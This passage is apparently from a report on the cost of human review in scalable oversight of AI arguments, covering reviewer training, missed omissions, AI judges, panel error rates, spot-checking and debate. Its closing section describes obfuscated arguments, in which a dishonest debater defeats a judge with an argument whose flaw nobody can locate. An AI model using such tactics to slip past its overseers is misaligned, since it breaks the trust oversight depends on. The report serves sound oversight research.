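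All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The published percentages correspond to 13 of 52 correct answers before the teaching and 24 of 52 after. But the study had no comparison group that attempted the new puzzles without the teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from the new puzzles being easier. Before the teaching, a filter meant to keep only teachable concepts had removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

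The grandmasters still got more than half of the new puzzles wrong. Sometimes they mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one. A reviewer who has just learned a concept may likewise recognise it but not trust it enough to change a verdict.

### Finding something the reviewer already knows

An explanation has to start from a concept that both people have. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, modelled the search for one. Their explainer tries one concept after another until one turns out to be familiar to the other person, and then builds a path from it to the new idea. In the simplest version, where every concept connects to every other:

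**Expected number of attempts = concepts the explainer knows ÷ (concepts both people know + 1)**

Suppose the explainer knows 100 relevant concepts. Finding one that the reviewer also knows takes 50 attempts on average if they share only one, 20 if they share four, and five if they share 19. A few shared concepts save a lot of time, which is a reason to choose reviewers from a neighbouring field. A geologist would probably need far less teaching than a lawyer to judge the stone-tool step.

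In the model, an explanation can also fail when both people are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly. Each failed attempt is evidence that they have less in common than they hoped, so it can be rational to stop before finding the connection. Truong and colleagues worry that people will then simply trust the explainer, which in their main case is an AI system.

The numbers overstate the effort a good teacher needs to find a shared concept, because a good teacher asks what the learner knows instead of trying concepts blindly. The model also assumes that the learner accepts any path from the shared concept, however long, so the numbers understate the effort of teaching from there.

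### Half an hour with a search engine

It takes less effort to give capable people internet access and let them teach themselves. The best-known evidence comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues built with experts in those fields and meant to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent over 30 minutes per question on average and answered 34% correctly. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding cases that the experts themselves later flagged.

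Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. A rough correction for guessing is:

**Share of questions a person can really answer = (accuracy − 25%) ÷ 75%**

This gives 12% for the non-experts and 53% to 65% for the experts. The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random, but some will rule out an option and others will choose a tempting wrong one. Still, the corrected scores show that half an hour of searching gave skilled people very little of what the experts knew.

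GPQA's questions were designed to be hard to answer with a web search, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary work. GPQA also tests whether people can find an answer. A reviewer's task is easier in one respect, because the argument is already written out, but a flawed argument can mislead them. When Recchia and colleagues adapted GPQA for their own collection, they asked experts to write flawed solutions that could convince a non-expert even after the non-expert had spent time on the internet.

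Hiring experts reduces this problem but does not remove it. The experts on that project still disagreed with the question writers often enough that the researchers marked seven questions as unreliable.

AI models have since passed the experts on these questions. In September 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page scored about 95% on the hardest 198, which Rein and colleagues selected because most non-experts got them wrong. A non-expert reviewing that model's answers would therefore have to find a few errors among questions they usually couldn't answer correctly after half an hour of searching.

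More time alone may not be enough. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), people without a biology background had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those who could also use AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and did better than experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. But the models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices' higher scores don't show that they had learned the biology. A trial in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), also suggests that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer.

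### One hour with a tutor

Nobody appears to have repeated the GPQA test after teaching the non-experts. The closest large study of teaching uses easier material. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 students on questions like those in the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school, before and after an hour with a human tutor, an AI tutor or unrelated videos. The second test used different questions. The researchers work at the company Handshake AI, which recruited the students through its own platform.

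An hour with a human tutor raised scores by roughly 6 to 7 percentage points more than the videos did, or nearly two more correct answers out of 27. AI tutors did about as well. The tutors knew which questions each student had got wrong, so they could focus on specific weaknesses. Reviewers would rarely get such well-targeted teaching, because nobody knows in advance which steps they will misjudge.

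The study prices human tutoring at $75 an hour and $4.81 per percentage point gained. Those figures imply a gain of nearly 16 points, so the price per point seems to count improvement that students also made without a tutor. The cost is about $11 to $12 per point if we count only the 6 to 7 points that tutoring added, not including pay for the student's time.

The GRE tests verbal and mathematical skills that most of the students had already encountered. A reviewer who has never studied geology would have to learn new concepts, so one hour would probably achieve less.

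### What experienced readers do differently

Expertise includes knowing both the subject and how to read an argument. *Judging the plausibility of arguments in scientific texts* (von der Mühlen, Richter and colleagues, 2016) compared 20 first-year psychology students with 20 psychologists who were postdocs or close to finishing a doctorate. A chapter of von der Mühlen's dissertation gives the full results.

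Participants read two texts about smoking, each with 22 items. Five of the items were weak arguments. One explained why people are sensitive to nicotine by saying that they are susceptible to it. The other weak arguments used contradictions, irrelevant examples, false choices and overgeneralisations. The researchers asked participants to judge whether the reasons supported the claims and to ignore their own opinions about smoking. Participants didn't need specialist knowledge to detect any of the flaws.

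| | Psychologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements correct | 81% | 71% |
| Weak arguments accepted (misses) | 24% | 42% |
| Strong arguments rejected (false alarms) | 15% | 19% |
| Time per statement | 34.2 seconds | 23.9 seconds |
| Judgements based on the argument's internal consistency | 47% | 12% |
| Judgements based on intuition | 27% | 44% |
| Parts of an argument identified correctly | 66% | 42% |

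The difference in misses was much larger than the ten-point difference in overall accuracy. The students accepted nearly twice as many weak arguments as the psychologists, while the two groups' false-alarm rates did not differ significantly. The psychologists also took 43% longer per statement.

In a separate task, participants had to identify the parts of a short argument, including its claim, its evidence and the warrant that links them. The students recognised the warrant only 25% of the time. Participants who did better on this task were also better at judging arguments, which makes sense because a reader who can't find the warrant can't judge whether it holds.

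Scientific training may not have caused the difference. Jarrett (2016), in *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist*, points out that the study compared two existing groups, so people who go on to a doctorate may have been better at judging arguments from the start, or more motivated to follow the instructions. The texts were also close to the psychologists' own subject.

In her dissertation, von der Mühlen tested whether a single training session could teach these skills. Students who learned about the parts of an argument identified 64% of the warrants correctly, compared with 41% for students who had practised speed-reading, but they did not get better at judging whether arguments were sound. In a second experiment, she taught 27 students the common fallacies and how to check whether evidence supports a claim, and they got better at spotting weak arguments. The benefits of both courses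 had disappeared by the follow-up test. In the first experiment, that test came about four weeks later, so a project that trains reviewers once may need to train them again within a month.

### Spreading the cost of learning

If a reviewer uses a concept more than once, the time spent learning it can be divided among the steps:

**Learning time per step = time to learn the concept × reviewers per step ÷ steps that use the concept**

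The table applies this to an invented concept that takes 120 minutes to learn. It assumes that the same reviewers check all the steps.

| Steps that use the concept | One reviewer per step | Three reviewers per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 minutes | 360 minutes |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 10 | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 40 | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

A concept that takes far too long to teach for one step adds very little time per step if the reviewer uses it in 40. Steps share concepts when they come from several solutions to the same problem, as with the 48 proofs per problem that the Peking University undergraduates judged, or from many arguments in one narrow field. An argument that crosses fields, such as a malpractice case involving both medicine and law, may use many concepts only once or twice.

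Most steps need several concepts, and the ones that few other steps use can take up most of the learning time. For the stone tools, suppose a reviewer needs 120 minutes to learn how magnetic dating works and uses it in 40 steps, and 60 minutes to learn how animals and water disturb sediment and uses that in ten. The reviewer also needs 20 minutes to learn the layout of the site, which only this step requires. If each concept's learning time is divided evenly among the steps that use it, this step takes 3 + 6 + 20 = 29 minutes of learning, more than two-thirds of it on the site's layout.

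The total time spent learning a concept depends on how an organisation assigns the steps as well as how many there are. In factored evaluation, it could give 40 steps that rely on the same concept to 40 different people, but each would need two hours to learn it, for a total of 80 hours. If it instead gave one person 40 steps about dating from 40 unrelated arguments, the rest of each argument would stay hidden and the learning would take only two hours. However, a reviewer who has misunderstood the concept will repeat the mistake in every step that depends on it.

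The steps also have to arrive before the reviewer forgets the concepts. If learning fades as quickly as it did in von der Mühlen's experiments, a reviewer checking 40 steps spread over a year would need to be taught several times.

### Hiring experts or training generalists

Research projects have paid the following hourly rates for reviewers and tutors, or used them in their cost estimates.

| Person | Hourly rate | Source |
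|---|---|---|
| First-year psychology students | €8 | von der Mühlen and colleagues |
| Freelance fact-checkers | $15 to $25 | Min and colleagues |
| Medical experts | $22 to $35 | *Decide less, communicate more* |
| Psychology postdocs and doctoral students | €25 | von der Mühlen and colleagues |
| GRE tutors | $75 | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Experts answering questions about scientific papers | $50 to $100 | *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* |

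The last row comes from *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), whose nine human evaluators had up to a week for each quiz of 20 to 40 questions. The hourly rate in that row is based on the evaluators' own estimates of how long they worked.

At the rates in the psychology study, one judgement cost about 24 cents from a psychologist and 5 cents from a student, so about five student judgements cost the same as one from a psychologist. If the students' errors were independent, rejecting any argument that at least two of five students objected to would catch about 90% of the weak arguments and wrongly reject 24% of the strong ones. A single psychologist caught 76% and wrongly rejected 15%. Pooling students could therefore make sense when missing a weak argument does serious harm. But students who lack the same concept will tend to miss the same flaws, so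 the real benefit would be smaller. On GPQA-style questions, where most non-experts choose a wrong answer, adding more non-experts could even make the group more confident in a wrong answer.

Organisations can also screen generalists for careful reasoning, though this doesn't teach them the subject. When Barnes and Christiano got poor verdicts from workers on the recruitment site Positly, they introduced a short test of attentiveness and critical reasoning and accepted only people who answered all five questions correctly. Candidates also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

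Using generalists too early can waste money. For *SuperGPQA* (2025), a set of questions covering 285 graduate subjects, researchers first let crowd workers choose the sources. They spent a significant part of their early funding on unusable questions, then a lot of time correcting wrong answers taken from exercise websites. After that, they let only experts choose sources.

Training a generalist to replace an expert saves money only if there are enough steps to check. Suppose, as an invented example, that an expert earns $75 an hour, a generalist earns $20, and each takes ten minutes to check a step. The expert costs $12.50 per step and the generalist $3.33, so using the generalist saves $9.17 per step. Two hours of teaching by a $75-an-hour tutor cost $190, including the generalist's pay, which the savings cover after 21 steps. If the subject takes 40 hours of tutoring to learn, covering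 the cost takes about 415 steps.

Both figures assume that the trained generalist makes no more mistakes than the expert, which is unlikely after an hour or two of teaching. If it takes two generalists per step to match the expert's accuracy, the organisation has to train both and saves only $5.83 per step. The break-even point then rises from 21 steps to 66 with two hours of teaching, and from 415 to about 1,300 with 40 hours.

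## How hard is it to notice what a step leaves out?

A reviewer who has learned the concepts behind a step can still accept a bad one because they don't notice that something is missing. They can see a false statement, doubt it and look it up, but to notice an omission they have to work out what the step ought to contain, compare that with what is there, and decide when to stop looking.

### What can be missing

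A step can leave out evidence, a case, a condition, or a fact that would invalidate the inference. The table gives an example of each for the stone tools and what a reviewer would need to notice the gap.

| What is missing | Example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for part of the conclusion | Nothing shows that the tools came from this layer and not the one above | A close reading of the step |
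| A case | The step rules out a later pit but not a flood | Knowledge of how objects get into sediment |
| A condition | The magnetic date holds only if later heating has not reset the minerals | Knowledge of the dating method |
| A fact that cancels the inference | The excavation report describes burrows beside the find | The report, or someone who has read it |

Missing conditions are easy to overlook when a reviewer looks only at whether a topic comes up. *Beyond Omission* (2026) checked AI answers in Bengali and English against lists of the information each answer required. The three models did not omit critical items more often in Bengali than in English, but two of them scored clearly worse in Bengali on coverage and success. An answer can mention a safeguard, for instance, without saying when it applies.

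### The film that was banned in China

Participants in Ought's film-review experiment could have found one gap without reading the review. It was in the argument for the false claim that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China, which rested on four subclaims:

1. The critic emphasises what the film says politically about Chinese history.
2. The critic emphasises how the film criticises Chinese communism.
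3. The critic describes the film's politically charged reception.
4. The critic is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The first three subclaims show that the critic wrote about politics, but a critic can describe a film's politics without welcoming them. The fourth shows that the critic was glad, but about the film as a whole. None of them shows that the critic was glad because of the political statement.

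A reader can find the gap by imagining a critic for whom all four subclaims are true but the claim is false. The real critic, who admired the film's artistic treatment of history and was pleased that people could see it, fits this description. Participants may have missed the gap because every phrase in the claim matches something in the subclaims, so the argument looks complete to a reader who checks it phrase by phrase.

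Rebuttals had to be quotations, so the second expert could at best have quoted the critic's praise for the artistry. That would not have exposed the gap, since a critic can like both a film's art and its politics. In ordinary words, the objection is "None of these subclaims says the politics pleased the critic." It takes about three seconds to read and, at about 60 characters, would have fit within the rebuttal limit of about 200.

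### People rarely feel that something is missing

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,261 people in the United States. Participants read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side.

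People who had read only one side's arguments rated their information as adequate just as often as the control group did, with average ratings that matched to within about two percentage points. But 55% of the control group recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who had read only the arguments for it and about 23% of those who had read only the arguments against. People who had read only one side were also more confident than the control group, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations.

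The researchers then gave some of these participants the arguments they had not seen. About a third changed their recommendation, and the group then recommended a merger about as often as the control group. Participants could use the missing information once they had it, but nothing had prompted them to look for it. They were making a decision about an invented school and had not been told to search for gaps, so reviewers given that instruction might do better.

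People also differ in how much information they want before judging. In a pilot for *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, 104 people learned about a restaurant one attribute at a time, starting with the most important. After each one, they could ask for more or say they were ready to evaluate the restaurant. By the fifth attribute, 40% were ready, while 16% still wanted more after the twelfth. If reviewers vary as much, those told to stop when they feel they have enough will stop at very different points.

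*Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* (Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues, 2014), a consumer research paper, found that people were more sensitive to missing information, and judged more moderately, when they thought in concrete terms. Asking a reviewer to picture how each tool got into the ground might be an easy way to get the same effect, although judging an argument is a different task.

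Searching can also introduce a bias. Kim and Hedgcock (2025, *The Mere Search Effect*) found that people who had to search for a missing product attribute then relied on it more heavily when deciding. A reviewer who spends an hour finding out about a burrow may give it too much weight, which is a reason to let someone else decide whether it matters.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

Journals rely on peer reviewers to notice both false statements and omissions. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three test papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*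 adds that nearly a quarter of reviewers found one major error or none.

These reviewers took their time, averaging about 109 minutes per manuscript without training and 117 minutes with it, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review. That is roughly 40 minutes per major error found, although some of that time went to other tasks, such as assessing how interesting the paper was. Training only slightly affected how many errors they found. The averages combine major errors of every type, so they don't show whether omissions were harder to find than false statements.

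A more recent experiment by Biro and colleagues does separate omissions from false statements. They planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked doctors to review the drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors. This suggests that omissions are not especially hard for people to find compared with false statements, most of which the doctors also missed. It is only one experiment, though, and doctors have a good idea of what a message to a patient should contain, which a reviewer would lack when judging an unfamiliar argument.

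If reviewers miss omissions and false statements at the same rate, more of the undetected errors will be of the more common type, which in AI-written medical text is usually omission. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports results from Asgari and colleagues, who examined 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45%, compared with 1.47% for invented content. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues that found omissions in 25 of 100 summaries and invented content in two. Both studies could count only the omissions that their reviewers noticed, so the real rates may be higher.

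### What the remedies cost and what they recover

A reviewer can miss an omission by never thinking of it, or by thinking of it and wrongly concluding that the step covers it:

**Share of omissions caught = share the reviewer thinks to look for × share of those the reviewer then spots**

A checklist helps with the first factor because someone else has already worked out what to look for. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested a checklist based on CONSORT, a standard list of what the report of a medical trial should contain. The checklist split eight areas of CONSORT into specific yes-or-no questions. The study recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial report, trained them online and gave each of them one manuscript. They also compared the main outcome in the manuscript with the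 one in the trial's public registration, to see whether it had changed.

The researchers compared their answers with the reports journals had already received on the same manuscripts, which had an average of 2.5 ordinary reviewers each. Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers decided which items were really incomplete. These omissions occurred naturally, so they are closer to what reviewers meet in practice than inserted errors are.

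| Remedy | Reviewer's time | Omissions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary peer review (Chauvin and colleagues) | Not reported | 20% of incomplete items | 23% of complete items |
| One junior reviewer whose only task is the checklist (Chauvin and colleagues) | 30 minutes at most, plus training | 86% of incomplete items | 39% of complete items |
| The same junior reviewer, checking the trial's registration | Included in the 30 minutes | 61% of changed outcomes, against 11% in ordinary review | 23%, against 2% in ordinary review |
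| Emailed reminders to use a checklist (Cochrane) | Not reported | Probably little or no improvement | – |
| Second curator who compares a database record with its source (*A behind‐the‐scenes tour*) | A significant share of all curation work | 74 missing items across 97 papers | – |

Ordinary reviewers were slightly more likely to complain about a complete item than an incomplete one, so their complaints were almost useless for finding what was missing. They had many other things to assess, and nobody had asked them to go through the CONSORT checklist. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found that emailing reviewers a reminder to use it probably makes little or no difference, based on two studies of 421 manuscripts. The large gain came when someone's only job was to go through the checklist.

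That job took at most 30 minutes per manuscript, although the researchers did not monitor the time. Across all nine checks, each junior reviewer flagged about three real problems and two false ones, so the work took up to ten minutes per real problem. Sorting the real problems from the false alarms takes more time, which the study did not measure. The checklist was little help in one area, the reporting of harms, where junior reviewers flagged 97% of the incomplete items but also 92% of the complete ones.

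The junior reviewers' 86% catch rate also counts only omissions that were on the checklist. If the checklist covers half of the omissions that matter, their catch rate falls to 43%. CONSORT probably covers much more than half for medical trials, because researchers have revised it several times since 1996. A checklist for a new kind of argument would at first be based on much less experience.

For the stone tools, a short checklist might contain a burrow, a flood and a later pit. If looking up each one takes 3 to 20 minutes, as confirming a premise would, the three would add 9 to 60 minutes to the step, more than confirming its two premises would take. Each further possibility would add about the same time but would be less likely to matter, so when to stop depends on how much harm a miss would do.

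Access to the full source matters most for facts that would invalidate the inference, since a checker can't find them by thinking about the step alone. Comparing the manuscript with the registration raised the share of changed outcomes caught from 11% to 61%. But the junior reviewers still missed about two in five, even though they knew which document to open and what to look for.

A second person who has the source can catch omissions in other fields too. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* describes an immunology database where curators copy experimental results from published papers and a colleague checks each record against its paper. In a sample of 97 papers, the second person found 74 cases of missing data and 102 other curation errors. The analysis doesn't show how many omissions both people overlooked.

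An opponent paid to name what is missing could save the reviewer most of this work. If the opponent has read the excavation report and mentions the burrows, the reviewer has one thing to look up instead of an open-ended list. The reviewer also has a reason to stop when the opponent has nothing more to add. But the opponent still has to spend time reading, and won't be able to help if they have never heard of burrows.

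No one seems to have measured how many omissions such an opponent would name or how long it would take. Ought's rebuttals come closest, but the rule about quotations prevented the second expert from naming the gap in the banned-film claim. Paying for each objection would also encourage trivial ones. Paying only for omissions that change the reviewer's verdict would reduce that problem but reward exaggeration.

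### Do AI models notice what is missing?

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The F1 score is 100% only if a model lists every missing line and nothing else. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and no model scored above 40% on code.

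Models found added text much more easily than missing text. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores on the original task by an average of 35.7%. Fu and colleagues suspect that omissions are harder to find because attention, the mechanism these models use to relate one piece of text to another, has no text to relate to in a gap. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and an ordinary file-comparison program would solve the task perfectly, so the test is useful mainly as evidence that finding an omission is a different skill from finding an addition.

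In a more practical test, Fox and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of medical notes that differed in one fact. In 298 pairs the flawed note omitted something said in the consultation, and in the others it added or altered something. Eight versions of an AI judge read the transcript and scored each note. Depending on the version, the judge gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it omitted something, compared with 50% for guessing.

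In practice, a judge sees one note without the correct version to compare it with. The most accurate of the eight versions flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its warnings were almost useless. Rewording the instructions or asking several times made little difference.

The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both replace the open question of what is missing with a series of closed questions, as the CONSORT checklist does. But a long list can cause too many false alarms. A crude version that listed about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because no real note records everything.

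Graders also need a written standard to decide which missing details matter. Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade how serious each missing detail would be. The models' agreement (kappa) was 0.18 without a written scale and 0.66 with one, although the two comparisons used different models and details.

Most of these results come from one family of models that had little or no room to reason before answering. A judge from Google's Gemini family did better on single notes. One version caught about 20% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged at most 3.6% of the complete ones. Newer models may well improve both rates. The main methods also failed when a note stated a fact twice and the researchers removed only one mention, for example by deleting a finding from the examination section but leaving it in the diagnosis.

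Both tests gave the models a complete source that contained whatever was missing. A reviewer of the stone-tool step may have no such source. If the excavators never noticed the burrow, the reviewer, whether a person or a model, would have to know that animals dig through sediment and think to ask about it.

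## How does the cost grow as arguments get longer and errors matter more?

Settling terms, learning concepts and looking for omissions are costs of checking a single step. If people check every step of an argument, the total grows in proportion to its length:

**Total time = number of steps × time per step**

At the Salesforce project's 16.5 minutes per step, checking an argument of 100 steps would take 27.5 hours, and checking one of 1,000 steps would take 275 hours. But a longer argument gives reviewers more chances to make a mistake, so keeping the verdict on the whole argument equally reliable takes more effort per step.

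### How small errors add up

When an argument needs every one of its steps, a reviewer who wrongly rejects one sound step rejects the whole argument. If false alarms strike each step independently:

**Chance that a sound argument passes = (1 − false-alarm rate)^(number of steps)**

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a sound argument of 100 steps passes only 37% of the time.

| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
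|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real reviewers are near the top of this table. The lawyers who rechecked agreed sentences for *FindTheFlaws* wrongly flagged about 4% of the sound ones. At that rate, an argument of 17 sound steps has about a 50% chance of passing without a false flag.

A reviewer is as likely to overlook any given flaw in a 10-step argument as in a 1,000-step one, but longer arguments usually contain more flaws, so at least one is more likely to survive the check. If the author gets 1% of the steps wrong and the reviewer misses 18% of the flaws, as those lawyers did, the chance that at least one flaw survives is about one in six for 100 steps and five in six for 1,000. For that chance to stay constant, the miss rate has to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the length.

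### Adding reviewers

The usual way to lower the error rate is to have several people judge each step and go with the majority. Three reviewers reach the wrong verdict only if at least two of them are wrong. If each errs with probability p, independently of the others:

**Error rate of three reviewers = 3p²(1 − p) + p³**

If three independent checkers each have a 5% error rate, their majority vote is wrong about 0.7% of the time, but it takes three times the effort of a single check. The table shows results for larger panels checking a sound argument of 100 steps.

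| Reviewers per step | Error rate per step | Judgements in total | Chance that the argument passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 300 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 500 | 89% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 700 | 98% |

Each additional pair of reviewers cuts the error rate five- to sevenfold, so the panel can grow slowly as the argument gets longer. For 1,000 steps, nine reviewers per step give a sound argument a 97% chance of passing. That takes 9,000 judgements, about 13 times the 700 needed for 100 steps.

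An organisation that is mainly worried about false alarms needs far fewer judgements. One reviewer checks all 100 steps, and two more people check only the steps the reviewer objects to. In a sound argument, the reviewer will wrongly object to about five steps, so the total is about 110 judgements instead of 300. The false-alarm rate falls to about 0.5%. The miss rate stays at about 5%, because nobody rechecks a flawed step that the first reviewer accepted.

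These calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which is often false. Everyone who read only the quotations about "kids" in Ought's experiment lacked the same information, and a larger panel would have lacked it too. Suppose that the 5% error rate includes 2% of steps that every reviewer gets wrong. Three reviewers then have an error rate of 2.3% instead of 0.7%, and no panel, however large, can get below 2%. A sound argument of 100 steps would therefore pass at most 13% of the time.

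Reviewers can also share a bias. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) warns that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight. One clinician in *FindTheFlaws* agreed with an AI model less often after hearing that it was usually wrong, and a whole panel told the same thing might shift together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) argues that AI safety research includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On such tasks, choosing reviewers with different training would probably help more than adding reviewers of the same kind. For example, a geologist and an archaeologist are less likely to overlook the same burrow than two archaeologists from the same department.

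### Smaller steps or larger ones

A long argument can be split into many small steps or a few large ones. Small steps are quicker to judge, but each one adds a fixed amount of work, because the reviewer has to understand the context and someone has to restate the terms. Large steps require less of this work per line, but the reviewer has to consider how each line bears on the others, and the number of pairs of lines grows with the square of the step's length.

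The table uses invented numbers for a 100-line argument. Getting oriented takes three minutes per step, and judging a step takes half a minute times the square of its length in lines.

| Lines per step | Steps | Minutes per step | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.5 | 350 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| 4 | 25 | 11 | 275 |
| 10 | 10 | 53 | 530 |

Checking takes the least effort here when each step is two or three lines long. If getting oriented takes ten minutes, because the subject is unfamiliar or the terms are hard to define, the best length rises to four or five lines. The best steps may therefore be longer for arguments about the world than for arguments in mathematics, where a symbol needs little explanation.

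Smaller steps don't necessarily make the verdict more reliable. Cutting one step into four gives the reviewer four chances to raise a false alarm, so it helps only if the false-alarm rate for each piece falls below a quarter of the original rate. If different reviewers check the pieces, they may also interpret a restated term differently. Ought's experiment comes closest to testing this, but the gain from using about four steps instead of one was too small to distinguish from chance. The longer arguments also had different subclaims and needed more judgements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size.

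### Rare flaws and tired reviewers

The miss rate, which we have treated as fixed so far, depends on how long people have been working and how often there is something to find. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a dial in equal jumps and reported the occasional double jump, a task modelled on watching a radar screen. During two-hour sessions, they missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour.

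In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that this difference largely disappeared if people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. Wolfe's group later found that with more difficult images, the difference persisted even when people could make corrections.

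Spotting an object in a picture is very different from judging an inference, so these percentages can't be applied directly to reasoning. They suggest, though, that studies could understate how many flaws reviewers would miss in practice. Annotators in the Salesforce project labelled 42% of the steps incorrect, while someone overseeing a capable AI system might see one flawed step in 100. If the miss rate rose as it did in Wolfe's experiment, about four times as many flaws would get through as the study had predicted.

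An organisation can plant flawed steps to raise the share of steps that are flawed and to measure how many flaws its reviewers miss. If one step in 100 is flawed, planting ten more raises the share to 10% and adds a tenth to the work. Raising the share to half would take 98 planted steps and nearly double the work. The planted flaws have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them and still miss the real ones.

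Shorter sessions might reduce tiredness, but the time it takes to learn a concept is then spread over fewer steps. At 16.5 minutes per step, a reviewer who stops after half an hour has finished fewer than two steps and has to recall the background next time.

### Checking a sample

Checking only some of the steps saves time, but how much it reveals depends on how many flaws there are. If a share f of the steps is flawed and a reviewer checks k steps chosen at random:

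**Chance of finding at least one flaw ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^k**

If a reviewer checks 50 steps of a 1,000-step argument that has one flaw, they have a 5% chance of finding it. If the argument has 50 flaws, they have about a 92% chance of finding at least one.

To have a 95% chance of finding a flaw, a reviewer needs to check about 3 ÷ f steps, where f is the fraction of steps that are flawed. That is about 60 steps if 5% are flawed and about 300 if 1% are, whether the argument has 1,000 steps or a million. But if one bad step is enough to make a million-step argument fail, f could be as low as one in a million, and the reviewer would have to check nearly all of the steps.

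Reviewers' errors make sampling less informative. At the lawyers' 4% false-alarm rate, a reviewer who checks 50 steps of a sound argument objects to at least one 87% of the time. An objection is therefore weak evidence of a flaw until other people confirm it. Checking the objections takes little effort, since a sound argument draws only about two per 50 steps.

Sampling works well when a false conclusion requires many false steps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that we would believe if most published papers supported it. If someone says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim when most do not, at least 17 of those 66 must have been misreported. Checking one of the 66 at random would then expose the lie about a quarter of the time, and checking ten would expose it about 95% of the time. If the person instead says that 50 of the 99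 papers support the claim, one misreported paper is enough to reverse the result, and the reviewer has to check all 50.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, turn this into a method that needs only one AI system, without an opponent. If a conclusion stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers behind it are wrong, a checker can rely on a number of spot checks roughly proportional to 1/ε. They suggest making arguments more tolerant of errors by rephrasing questions or asking several people, though rephrasing a question won't fix a mistake that everyone shares. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check every answer.

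### Obfuscated arguments

Debate was supposed to do better than random sampling because an opponent who knows where the flaw is can point it out to the judge. Barnes and Christiano found that the opponent often doesn't know. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters can tell that the conclusion is false, but neither can say which step is wrong.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and nobody has published the factors of this one. Asked whether RSA-2048 has prime factors, the honest debater reports that such a test says it does and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

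1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.
3. It therefore has no prime factors.

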